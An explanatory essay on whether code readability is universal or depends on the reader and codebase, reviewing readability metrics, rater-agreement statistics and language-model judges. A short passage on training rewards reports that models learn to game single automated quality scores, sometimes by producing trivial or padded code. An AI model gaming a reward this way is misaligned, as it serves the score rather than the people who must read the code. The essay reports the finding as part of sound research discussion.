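# Is code readability universal, or relative to the reader and the codebase?

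## What is code readability, and what does it mean to call it universal or relative?

Code readability is how easily a person can understand source code from its text. It matters because programmers spend an estimated 30 to 70 percent of their working time reading code, according to figures cited in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022). Researchers have studied readability experimentally since the late 1970s, and some have built programs that assign any piece of code a readability score. Scoring code this way assumes that readability is universal, meaning that it is the same for every reader and in every codebase. Others consider readability relative, meaning that it depends on who reads the code or on the code that surrounds it.

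A small Python function that picks the even numbers out of a list is enough to raise the question. Here it is with an explicit loop:

```python
def evens(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            result.append(n)
    return result
```

And here as a list comprehension, a Python form that packs the loop, the test and the building of the new list into one expression:

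```python
def evens(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
```

Both versions are correct. A programmer who writes Python every day may understand the second at a glance, since a `for` and an `if` inside square brackets always mean "build a list by filtering another". In the loop version, the same programmer has to check that the list starts empty and that nothing else gets added to it. A programmer who came to Python from C may well find the loop easier, and neither reader is mistaken. The loop's lines appear in the order they run, whereas the comprehension uses `n` before showing where it comes from.

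### What the word covers

Readability is a property of the code. Comprehension is what a reader understood, and it shows in answers, errors or time on a task. Wyrich and colleagues point out that a person can find code readable without having understood it. A misleading name is enough to cause this. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which the code computed a minimum and stored it in a variable called `max`.

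Usage in the field is untidy. Feitelson keeps "reading" for the bare recognition of symbols and structure. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, file spacing and indentation under legibility and leave readability to cover names and programming constructs. The broad sense is the one at stake in the dispute over universal scores, because it is the one that raters received. Buse and Weimer, in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, told theirs that readability was their own "judgment about how easy a block of code is to understand". (Feitelson objects that this makes theirs closer to a study of comprehensibility.)

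Rewriting code cannot remove difficulty that comes from the problem itself. For example, a function that turns two coordinates into an angle has to treat the quadrants and the axes separately. Borrowing a distinction from the software engineer Fred Brooks, Buse and Weimer call this complexity "essential" and readability "accidental", meaning that the task does not determine it and the programmer can change it. Their computed readability scores correlated weakly at most with a standard count of the paths through each method.

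Coding standards exist mainly to keep code uniform when many people write it, and code that follows every rule can still be slow to read. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa and da Costa (2026) checked all their test programs against PEP 8, the usual style guide for Python, but the 32 Brazilian undergraduates in the study took 55 percent longer to work out programs written with a list comprehension than equivalent programs written with a loop.

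### How researchers measure it

The easiest way to measure readability is to ask people to rate code. Buse and Weimer showed 120 students the same 100 Java fragments, averaging 7.7 lines, and asked them to score each from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). They cut the fragments out of their programs to remove context, and gave no further definition of readability because they wanted the students' own intuitions. A piece of code's pooled score is the mean or median of many such ratings.

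Other methods measure how readers perform on a task. Researchers ask them to answer questions about the code, predict its output for a given input, or change it, then count the correct answers or time the task. Eye trackers can also record where readers look during the task. Long or frequent fixations (pauses of the gaze) suggest effort, and regressions (jumps back to earlier text) suggest that the reader did not understand something. In the experiment by da Costa and da Costa, the students' gaze tended to move down the lines of a loop but kept returning to the one dense line of a comprehension. Those differences were not statistically significant when the researchers compared comprehensions with loops alone, so they illustrate the time result more than they confirm it. Among 54 studies that compared ways of writing code, Oliveira and colleagues counted 45 that used correctness, 30 that used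 opinion (9 of them exclusively), 27 that used time and only 4 that tracked eyes.

That last figure is a worry because developers' opinions of code sometimes conflict with how well they work with it. In *A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs' Understandability*, Zid, Zampetti and colleagues (2024) had 209 paid developers modify Python code and compare equivalent versions side by side. The developers did better at changing code that used lambdas (small unnamed functions written where they are needed) than code that used ordinary function definitions, yet they generally judged the procedural style more readable. Opinion and performance agreed on comprehensions, which the developers generally judged less readable than procedural code and also did worse at changing.

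Even time and errors can give different results. Feitelson describes an experiment in which loops that counted down took readers a little longer, while loops with an unusual start or end produced more mistakes. The suggested interpretation is that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise.

In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) set out to rank 14 measures of code comprehension. To create a benchmark, five experienced engineers ordered eight Java methods, each 18 to 22 lines long, from easiest to hardest to understand. The engineers worked alone, then saw each other's anonymous reasons, then argued in a forum. Next, 44 students read the same methods, answered questions about them and rated them. The researchers used Kendall's tau to check how closely each measure reproduced the engineers' order. Kendall's tau is the share of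 pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders.

| Measure taken from the students | Kendall's tau with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary of the function | 0.71 |
| Rating of how difficult the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how difficult the code was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
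| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correctness on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.86 means that 26 pairs fell in the engineers' order, and a tau of 0.50 means that 21 did. Ratings therefore reflect difficulty, but noticeably less well than timing readers and asking them about the code's output. Questions such as whether a given name appears in a condition seem to measure something other than difficulty.

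Eight methods is a very small sample, and only the five best measures reached statistical significance. The benchmark ranking is also an opinion that the engineers negotiated. When they ranked the methods independently, at least two engineers directly contradicted each other on 13 of the 28 pairs; after two rounds of discussion, this fell to 4. Discussion aimed at agreement tends to produce a single ranking, even if the engineers' separate reactions differed. And since Arvan and colleagues chose methods that needed no knowledge of any particular project, their result has no bearing on whether surrounding code matters.

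### Two statistics

Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If Ana ranks three functions 1, 2, 3 and Ben gives the same ranks, the correlation is 1. If he ranks them 3, 2, 1, it is −1. With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of functions and d is the difference between a function's two ranks. If Ben swaps only the last two functions, each is one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

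Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from the scores themselves, as 1 − D_o/D_e. D_o is the average disagreement between raters about the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If Ana scores the three functions 1, 2 and 3 on the five-point scale and Ben scores them 3, 4 and 5, they differ by two points every time, so with squared differences D_o is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4. Alpha is therefore 0, although Ana and Ben put the functions in the same order and their Spearman correlation is 1.

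A low alpha alone is therefore poor evidence that people want different code, because it may only mean that some of them rate more strictly than others.

### Three claims

People who call readability universal or relative could mean several things, and it helps to write them as functions.

- **Code-only:** readability = f(code). Buse and Weimer adopt this form outright when they describe readability as a "mapping from a code sample to a finite score domain". A number of this kind, the same for every reader and project, is a single score.
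- **Reader-relative:** readability = f(code, reader). Arvan and colleagues accept this in principle, even though they go on to build one ranking. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) puts it into practice by giving a language model a few of one developer's past verdicts and asking it to predict that developer's next one.
- **Codebase-relative:** readability = f(code, codebase). On this view a comprehension may be clear in a project full of comprehensions and a stumbling block in a project that has none.

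Readability could be relative to both the reader and the codebase, and the two effects are easy to confuse. People who work in a repository (the stored code and history of one project) get used to its style. If they find new code in that style clear, the reason may be that it matches the surrounding code, or that they are familiar with the style. An experiment would have to vary the reader and the surrounding code separately to tell these explanations apart.

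The code-only claim is also harder to refute than it looks. Nobody disputes that beginners find most code harder than experts do. What matters is whether they would put it in a different order. The ratings below are invented:

| Case | Readers | Loop | Comprehension | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | Newcomers | 3 | 2 | Loop |
| Level shift | Veterans | 5 | 4 | Loop |
| Rank reversal | Newcomers | 4 | 2 | Loop |
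| Rank reversal | Veterans | 3 | 5 | Comprehension |

In a level shift, one group finds every version easier to read than the other group does, but both groups rank the versions the same way. Readability is then the sum of a term that depends on the code and a term that depends on the reader, and the reader term cancels when two versions are compared. Readability is still relative to the reader in this case, but that makes no difference to which version a programmer should write. In a rank reversal, the groups rank two versions in opposite orders, so a ranking that puts either version first will be wrong for one of the groups.

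Pooling the scores does not help either, because the result depends on the mix of newcomers and veterans in the study. With equal numbers of each, both versions in the reversal case average 3.5, which suggests that readers are indifferent even though every one of them has a preference. With three newcomers to each veteran, the loop averages 3.75 and the comprehension 2.75. With three veterans to each newcomer, the comprehension averages 4.25 and the loop 3.25.

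In an intermediate case, both groups prefer the loop, but newcomers gain far more from it. One ranking then fits both groups, though a single score may mislead someone who has to weigh the gain in clarity against speed or brevity.

One study found something close to a pure level shift. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of String Interpolation on Program Readability* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Stefik, 2026) timed 314 people on two ways of putting a variable into text: joining the pieces with plus signs, or writing the variable's name inside the quotation marks. The plus signs slowed people down. Academic level also affected times slightly (p = .025), but the slowdown from the plus signs was about the same at every level (interaction F = 0.03). All but a dozen of the participants were undergraduates, so the finding is little evidence about professionals with twenty years of experience.

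### Why a reward raises the stakes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, a scorer gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rewards for code quality already exist. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the 0-to-10 score of Pylint, a tool that checks Python against a list of rules, and keeps the list fixed throughout training. *Themis* (2026) presents reward models that judge readability and maintainability among five criteria. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO to raise a computed quality score, and human experts who did not know which model had written which answer preferred the results. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, found that models learn to game single automated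 quality signals, in some cases by producing trivial code. Even if no model games the score and it accurately averages human opinion, a code-only reward does not account for the reader or the repository, so using it assumes that the code-only claim is true. An error in such a score does not change the code while people only measure with it, but once training raises the score, the model writes the favoured version everywhere. Under a rank reversal, each gain in reward then makes the code harder for some of the people who have to read it.

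## How well does a single learned score predict what people find readable?

The case for a single score depends on how well a program given only the code can predict strangers' readability ratings. If it can predict them well, much of what those readers respond to must be in the code. They might still have personal preferences, but these would be deviations from a shared judgement, and a training reward could reasonably target the shared part. The first serious attempt at such prediction dates from 2008, and the best models of 2026 still rely heavily on the features that worked then.

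### How Buse and Weimer built their metric

Each of Buse and Weimer's 100 Java fragments contains exactly three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments, function calls or returns, plus any comments, blank lines or loop headers before or between them. No fragment spans more than one method. The 120 students gave 12,000 ratings, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each fragment. The averages formed two clusters, with a natural dividing point at 3.14 on the five-point scale, so the researchers labelled fragments below that point "less readable" and the rest "more readable".

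They then described each fragment with 25 numbers that a program can calculate without analyzing what the code does. These include the average line length, the largest number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) in any line, and the average number of comments, loops and blank lines.

Last, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The one they chose uses the 25 numbers to estimate the probability that a fragment belongs in the "more readable" class, and that probability is the readability score. To avoid testing the classifier on fragments it had learned from, they split the 100 fragments into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

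The best classifiers classified 75 to 80 percent of the fragments correctly. The chosen classifier's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings, compared with 0.55 for a typical student's own ratings.

When Buse and Weimer trained the classifier on one feature at a time, the best predictors were the number of identifiers per line and the number of characters per line, and more of either lowered the score. Comments had about a third of the predictive power of the best feature. The average length of names had no predictive power, which is surprising given how often programmers are told to use descriptive names, although length is a poor measure of a name's quality.

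The researchers also compared the metric's scores with warnings from FindBugs, a tool that scans code for likely bugs, on 15 open-source Java programs with more than two million lines of code. After balancing the numbers of functions with and without warnings, they found that 90 percent of the functions the metric marked as less readable had a warning, but the metric missed about half of the functions that had one. Results were similar for functions that changed in the next release and for functions whose latest changes mentioned a bug. In the testing library JUnit, the share of functions scoring below 0.5 rose from 58.9 to 71.4 percent between the earliest and latest versions they examined, and FindBugs warnings also became more frequent.

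Length may explain part of this link between readability scores and bugs. *A Simpler Model of Software Readability* (Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu, 2011) found that a version of the metric classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. Long functions also have more room for bugs.

Buse and Weimer wrote that their metric was "not intended as the final or universal model of readability", and they warned against treating it as advice on writing code. For example, blank lines correlate with high ratings, but adding five after every line of code might not make it clearer. A model trained to raise the score could produce such padding.

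### Predicting an average and predicting a person

Buse and Weimer describe the metric as "just as good" as a human, which is true of one task, guessing the group's average rating. The students were not attempting that task. Each gave a personal opinion, and individual quirks and careless clicks pulled their ratings away from the average. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from averages in which the quirks of 120 people had largely cancelled out.

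The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the metric predicts one student. Suppose that every student's ratings have the same mean and the same spread. Write S for the metric's scores, M for the average ratings and xᵢ for the ratings of student i. Then:

average of corr(S, xᵢ) = corr(S, M) × average of corr(M, xᵢ)

With the figures above, this gives 0.71 × 0.55, or about 0.39. The same reasoning puts the correlation between two students picked at random at about 0.55², or 0.30. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear correlation and only approximate for Spearman's.)

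| Predictor of one student's ratings | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Another student, picked at random | 0.30 |
| The metric | 0.39 |
| The average of all 120 students | 0.55 |

The metric therefore predicts a student's ratings better than a random classmate's ratings do, which supports the universal view. But even a score that predicted the average perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.55 with a typical student's ratings, leaving about 70 percent of their variation unexplained. We can't tell from these figures how much of that remainder is lasting taste and how much is noise.

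Buse and Weimer divided the students into first-years, second-years, third- and fourth-years, and graduate students. The metric did about equally well in all four groups, and in each it agreed with the group's average more closely than the group's own members did. The students' agreement with their group's average rose with experience, from a correlation of under 0.5 for first-years to about 0.6 for third- and fourth-years, but graduate students did not follow this trend.

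However, the researchers trained a separate version of the metric on each group's ratings, so equal performance does not mean that the groups liked the same code. If first-years had preferred short lines and graduate students long ones, the two versions could have learned opposite weights for line length and predicted ratings equally well. Training on one group and testing on another would have been more informative. The range of experience was also narrow, since all participants came from courses at one university and only ten were graduate students.

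### Fewer features, then better ones

Posnett and colleagues objected that 25 features were too many to fit to 100 average ratings, for which a common rule of thumb allows 5 to 10. Working from the same ratings, they got better results with three:

z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L is the number of lines, and H measures how evenly the text is spread over different characters. V is the code's "volume", which is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. More symbols, or more varied ones, lower the score. Spreading the same symbols over more lines raises it, and one extra line offsets about 12 units of volume.

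Formulas like this leave out the meaning of names and comments. Scalabrino et al. (2018) built a model that adds features of the text, such as whether the comments and the code use the same words and how specific the names are. Structural and textual features together predicted ratings more accurately than structural features alone.

The strongest result for a single score came in October 2026. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, kept a simple formula but used language models to measure some of the features that go into it. One of their main tools is surprisal, which is how unexpected a piece of code is to a language model that has read everything before it. For a token t (a word or fragment of a word), it is:

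surprisal(t) = −log₂ p(t | preceding code)

A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In one illustration, Wang and Barr kept the preceding code fixed and changed only a variable's name. Names that suited the context had low surprisal, and vague, misleading and scrambled names had progressively higher surprisal.

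Their other tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text so that pieces with related meanings get similar lists. From 228 candidate measurements, they kept 11:

- Four are counts of the older kind: operators per line, comparisons per line, the length of the longest line, and the balance between compound expressions and plainly stated values.
- Two use embeddings. They measure how many different patterns of computation and control the code contains and how widely its names scatter in meaning.
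- Five use surprisal. They cover the most surprising constants, the beginnings of names, the values assigned to variables, unevenness among declarations, and short names that are hard to predict without looking much further up.

The score is a weighted sum of these 11 numbers. Wang and Barr chose the weights with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. Every weight was negative, so increasing any of the numbers lowers the score. They repeated the fit with 15 combinations of language and embedding models, and every weight stayed negative.

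### How well the 2026 model transfers

Wang and Barr gathered 1,100 samples with human ratings from five public datasets and a small one of their own. The datasets used different scales, so Wang and Barr converted the ratings in each to percentile ranks. They fitted the weights on five datasets and predicted the ratings in the sixth, leaving out each dataset in turn.

The table compares their results with those of the three-feature formula from 2011 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to score each sample from 0 to 20 on six criteria, such as nesting and clarity of intent. The numbers are Spearman correlations with pooled human scores.

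| Code that people rated | 11 features | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Java programs (Wang and Barr's own set) | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.500 |
| 100 Java fragments (Buse and Weimer's set) | 0.674 | 0.206 | 0.751 |
| 200 Java methods | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.519 |
| 360 fragments in Java, Python and CUDA | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.470 |
| 304 Java classes | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.606 |
| 119 further Java fragments | 0.540 | 0.604 | 0.324 |
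| Average | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.528 |

An average correlation of 0.638 is a good result for a formula with 11 inputs. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, a formula with that correlation puts about 73 percent of pairs in the same order as the pooled ratings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 11-feature model is also the most consistent. Its lowest correlation is 0.540, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's correlations range from 0.206 to 0.759.

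One of the student-rated fragments shows how GPT-6.1 Sol went wrong. Its three statements select a row in a table, fetch a program from it and build a menu. The students rated it 2.6 out of 5 on average, lower than most of the other fragments. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20, even though its explanation mentioned the one-letter variable name, the unexplained numbers and true/false values, and the long final line. The 11-feature model ranked the fragment almost exactly where the students had.

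Still, the 11 features' lead over GPT-6.1 Sol comes almost entirely from two datasets, the student-rated fragments and the set of 17 programs. A language model wrote those programs, some to be clear and some to be confusing, and only two people rated them. On the other four datasets, the two methods are nearly tied, with averages of 0.571 for the 11 features and 0.565 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The four counts, which are the older kind of feature, still matter most. Removing them lowers the average correlation from 0.638 to 0.475, compared with 0.545 for removing the surprisal features and 0.596 for removing the embedding features. Students in Virginia in 2008 found crowded lines harder to read, and crowding still helps to predict how other people rate quite different code. This is probably the best evidence that part of readability is common to most readers.

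The correlation of 0.638 is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Wang and Barr used the ratings in all six datasets to choose their 11 features, so leaving out a dataset tests only the weights, and the correlation on a seventh dataset could well be lower. The samples are also mostly Java, with five Java-only datasets supplying 740 of the 1,100.

A more basic limit is that the model predicts pooled scores, which can hide opposite preferences. The pooled score is usually an average, but in one dataset it is the share of people who voted "readable".

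### Choosing between two versions of the same code

All these correlations come from ranking unrelated pieces of code. Programmers more often need to compare two versions of the same piece, as does anyone using a score as a training reward. *Improving Source Code Readability* (Fakhoury et al., 2019) tested earlier models on changes that developers had made to their own projects and described as readability improvements. The models failed to detect the improvements, so a high correlation on a benchmark did not guarantee that a model could detect the edits developers care about.

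A better model is still possible. *A Model to Detect Readability Improvements in Incremental Changes* describes one designed for developers' edits. When tested on changes it had not seen, 79.2 percent of those it labelled as readability improvements were correct, and it found 67 percent of all improvements. Earlier models may have struggled partly because they had learned from isolated fragments instead of edits.

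Wang and Barr addressed the same weakness by making code worse on purpose. They took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects such as Spring Framework and Django, and applied 13 changes to each class, one at a time. The changes included deleting comments, replacing names with misleading ones, inserting code that never runs, removing line breaks, and rewriting `for` loops as `while` loops. A model passed if it scored the altered version lower than the original by any amount.

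| Model | Java variants scored lower | Python variants scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| 11 features | 93.8% | 87.6% |
| 3 features | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The three-feature formula did worse than chance, which fits what Fakhoury and colleagues found about older models. The 11-feature model did far better, including in Python, which made up very little of its training data. It did worst on rewritten Python loops, where it lowered the score in only 60 percent of cases.

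This answers only part of the objection, because the edits are artificial and nobody rated the altered classes. Wang and Barr assumed that each change makes code less readable because it reverses an improvement identified in earlier studies. That assumption is safe for misleading names and dead code, which hardly any reader would want. But because readers would largely agree on such changes, the test has little bearing on whether readability is universal. A model could pass it every time and still be unreliable on pairs such as the loop and the list comprehension, where competent readers may disagree.

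### One number for different problems

Two pieces of code can also earn the same score for different reasons. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, trained a readability score and used it to compare human-written Python with code from five language models on 2,735 tasks. The averages were close, such as 3.25 for AI-written code and 3.15 for human-written code on LeetCode programming puzzles.

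Two of the researchers then read 1,000 pairs and noted what made the lower-scoring version of each harder to read. Human-written code most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. The problems in AI-written code included needless complexity, comments that only repeated the code, and calls to unfamiliar libraries, even though the researchers had picked the best-scoring AI version for each task. Someone who knows the libraries but hates inconsistent formatting would presumably not find the two kinds of code equally readable.

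Wang and Barr's model helps somewhat here because its score is a weighted sum, which shows how much each feature contributes. For the menu-building fragment, operator density lowered the score most (−0.264), followed by surprising constants (−0.118). A programmer can act on these deductions or ignore the ones that don't bother them, but a reward based on the total uses the same weights for everyone.

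### Ratings and actual understanding

The most serious challenge to a single score comes from research that measured comprehension. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019), 63 people, most of them undergraduates and 13 of them professional developers, read Java methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines. They could look up other parts of the program and search the web. When they thought they understood a method, they clicked a button to hide it, then answered three questions about it. In total, they made 444 attempts at 50 methods.

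The researchers used Kendall's tau to correlate 121 metrics with several measures of comprehension, including correct answers and time. The metrics included the features behind the earlier readability models and a complete readability score. No metric had a correlation above 0.16 in absolute value with any measure. Of the 73 metrics left after removing near-duplicates, 51 did not reach 0.1 with any measure. Combining the metrics helped a little, but the best model was still wrong for 33 percent of attempts when predicting whether a person would answer at least two of the three questions correctly.

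A four-line example in the paper, which fetches a cookie for a web address and adds it to a request, suggests why. Readability models would score the code well because it is short and its names are sensible. But a reader who has never used the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error. That information is not in the code, so a score computed only from the code cannot reflect whether a reader knows it.

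The universal view can be partly defended, because differences in method explain some of the gap between these correlations, though probably not all of it. Buse and Weimer's 0.71 is a correlation with the average of 120 people, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues compared each metric with single attempts by single people. Differences between individuals would lower their correlations even if a metric predicted average comprehension fairly well. Their test was also coarse, with only three questions per method, and Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation on the same data.

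The 2026 results do not answer this objection, because Wang and Barr predicted ratings and did not test whether people understand higher-scoring code faster or more accurately. Ratings and comprehension can diverge, as they did for lambdas in the experiment by Zid and colleagues, so a model could get better at predicting ratings without getting better at predicting comprehension.

Scalabrino and colleagues also found that the share of questions that developers answered correctly varied about as much among developers reading the same method (average variance 0.13) as among methods read by the same developer (0.12). A single score, which is the same for every reader, cannot account for any of the variation among developers reading the same method.

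## When raters disagree, is it taste or noise?

If one student rates a fragment 2 and another rates it 5, they may want different things from code, or one of them may have misread it. The difference matters for a training reward, which could treat readers differently to serve lasting preferences but should average out careless ratings. We can't tell the two apart in most published ratings, because researchers asked each person about each piece of code only once.

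### The parts of a rating

A rating can be written as a sum. If person j rates snippet i on occasion k, then:

rating = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + tᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- sᵢ is the snippet effect, or how much clearer than average the raters as a group find snippet i.
- rⱼ is the rater effect, or how generous person j is with every snippet.
- tᵢⱼ is the snippet-by-rater effect, or how much person j's lasting opinion of snippet i differs from what the first three terms predict. "Taste" is a convenient name for it, although it also covers knowledge, such as already knowing the library that the snippet calls.
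- eᵢⱼₖ is error, which changes from one occasion to the next. It includes tiredness, misreading and wavering between a 3 and a 4.

If one rater scores every snippet higher than another rater does by about the same amount, they differ only in overall leniency (r). If they rank the snippets in a different order, they may differ in taste (t). Rating error can also change the order, but a reversal caused by error will tend to disappear when the same people rate the code again.

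Suppose the average rating is 3, a fragment is half a point clearer than average, and Ana is half a point more generous than average. We would expect her to give it a 4, but she gives it a 5. The extra point could be taste, error or some of each, and we can't tell which from other people's ratings, however many we collect. If Ana rates the fragment again a month later, any taste for it will raise her rating again, but a new error is as likely to lower her rating as to raise it.

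The same logic works for a whole dataset. Write S, T and E for the variances of the snippet effect, taste and error. The rater effect drops out of correlations because it adds the same amount to all of a person's ratings. Then:

correlation between two people = S / (S + T + E)

correlation between one person's two rounds of ratings = (S + T) / (S + T + E)

Subtracting the correlation between different raters from the correlation between one rater's repeated ratings gives the share of variation due to taste. For Buse and Weimer's students, the correlation between raters is roughly 0.30. The correlation between repeated ratings is unknown, because each student rated each fragment only once. The table uses two invented values for it to show how much the share due to taste would change.

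| Correlation between a student's two rounds | Shared judgement | Taste | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

If students disagree because their tastes differ, a reward tailored to each student could explain more of that student's ratings than any single score. If the disagreement is mostly noise, a tailored reward would have almost nothing to learn.

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it in the second round, which makes error look like taste, so the two rounds should be weeks apart. A large T doesn't guarantee that raters rank any snippets in opposite orders. If Ana uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 and Ben gives only 3s and 4s, the model will count part of the difference as taste even if they never reverse the order of two snippets.

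Repeating a rating is much easier with a language model than with a person. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine models scored the same code several times, and a model's score changed between runs in roughly 9 to 15 percent of cases. The code and the model stayed the same, so all of this variation is noise.

### Why both sides can cite the same ratings

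Even without repeated ratings, researchers can square the correlation between two sets of ratings to estimate how much of their variation is shared. In Buse and Weimer's study, a typical student's ratings had a correlation of about 0.55 with the average, so about 30 percent of their variation was shared with the group and the rest was a mix of taste and error.

An average of several people's ratings looks much better. Suppose that nine people rate some code and the agreement between single raters is 0.23. If the total variance of one person's ratings is 1, the snippet effect accounts for 0.23 of it, and taste and error account for 0.77. Averaging nine people leaves the snippet effect alone but divides the rest by nine, to about 0.086. The share of variation in the average that comes from the snippets is then 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.086), or about 0.73. The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula:

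reliability of an average of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the agreement between single raters. A reliability of 0.73 means that if another nine people of the same kind rated the same code, their averages would have a correlation of about 0.73 with those of the first nine.

The average rating mostly reflects the code (0.73), which supports the view that readability is universal. But the code's shared quality explains less than a quarter of what any one person thinks (0.23), which supports the view that readability is relative. The two findings are compatible because they describe the same ratings, first averaged and then taken individually.

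However, the 0.73 is not evidence against taste, because averaging cancels differences in taste as well as error. If large panels were split evenly between people who love list comprehensions and people who hate them, their average rating would be very reliable but would describe nobody's opinion.

Agreement also depends on which code people rate. If some snippets are excellent and others are awful, S is large and raters will seem to agree closely. Two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 on the 17 deliberately clear or confusing programs in Wang and Barr's own set. Agreement would probably be lower for 17 ordinary programs from one well-kept project.

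### Nine students and 124 Java methods

The figure of 0.23 is the Krippendorff's alpha for scores that nine computer science students gave to 124 Java methods on a five-point scale, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. The 0.73 is an approximation because alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement, unlike the coefficient that the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. Agreement was much higher on the other tasks they examined. Alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75 for ratings of code summaries. For commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change, it was 0.57 for one quality and 0.69 for another.

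He and his colleagues then sorted the methods by how many of the nine scores matched the median. For 59 methods, at least five scores matched, and alpha was 0.35. For another 56, or 45 percent of the methods, three or four scores matched, and alpha was only 0.12. For the last nine methods, alpha was −0.02. Part of this decline comes from using the same ratings to sort the methods and to measure agreement. But even the methods with the most consensus had a low alpha.

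Their main purpose was to test language models as judges of code. Researchers usually measure how well a judge's scores agree with the median human score, then compare that with how well humans agree with each other. By that standard, the model Mistral Large scored higher than the students, with an alpha of 0.28 against their 0.23. The comparison is unfair because a pooled score is easier to agree with than another person's score. Buse and Weimer's metric only seemed "just as good" as a human for the same reason.

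For a fairer baseline, He and colleagues compared each student's scores with the median of the other eight, and calculated a single alpha of 0.40 from all 1,116 pairs of scores. This is the value we would expect from the earlier figure. If single raters agree at 0.23, the correlation between one rater and the average of eight others should be 0.23 / √(0.23 + 0.77/8), or about 0.40.

| Agreement with the median score | All 124 methods | 59 with most consensus | 56 with partial consensus |
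|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out student | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Across all the methods, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did significantly worse than a held-out student. Mistral Large also did worse, but not significantly. SE-Jury and CodeVisionary, which combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, did not differ significantly from a student in the main analysis. A stricter check compared both the held-out student and the judge with the same eight students' scores, and in that check CodeVisionary's lead over the student became significant.

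Some of the low alphas may come from differences in how strictly raters score, which Spearman correlation ignores. In Wang and Barr's tests, scores from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol had a moderate Spearman correlation with the average scores for all 200 methods.

A held-out student is also a low bar, because each student's own taste lowers their correlation with the nine-student average. A judge that captured the snippet effect perfectly would correlate with that average at about √0.73, or 0.85. CodeVisionary's 0.52 is well below the 0.85 that a single score per snippet could reach.

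The most disputed code snippets also have the most error in their ratings, so looking for taste in them can mislead. He and colleagues found this problem with the code summaries. GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge better than people did on the summaries where human raters disagreed most, but a human rater put in the model's place had a similar advantage. The original raters looked bad on these summaries because the researchers had selected the ones where those raters disagreed.

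### Predicting one person's ratings

A personalised model can test for taste indirectly. If a person's past ratings help predict their next one, beyond showing how strict they are, some of the disagreement must be lasting. Vitale and colleagues tried this in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, using Buse and Weimer's ratings and those of the nine students who rated 200 Java methods. They grouped scores of 1 and 2 as "unreadable", 3 as "neutral", and 4 and 5 as "readable".

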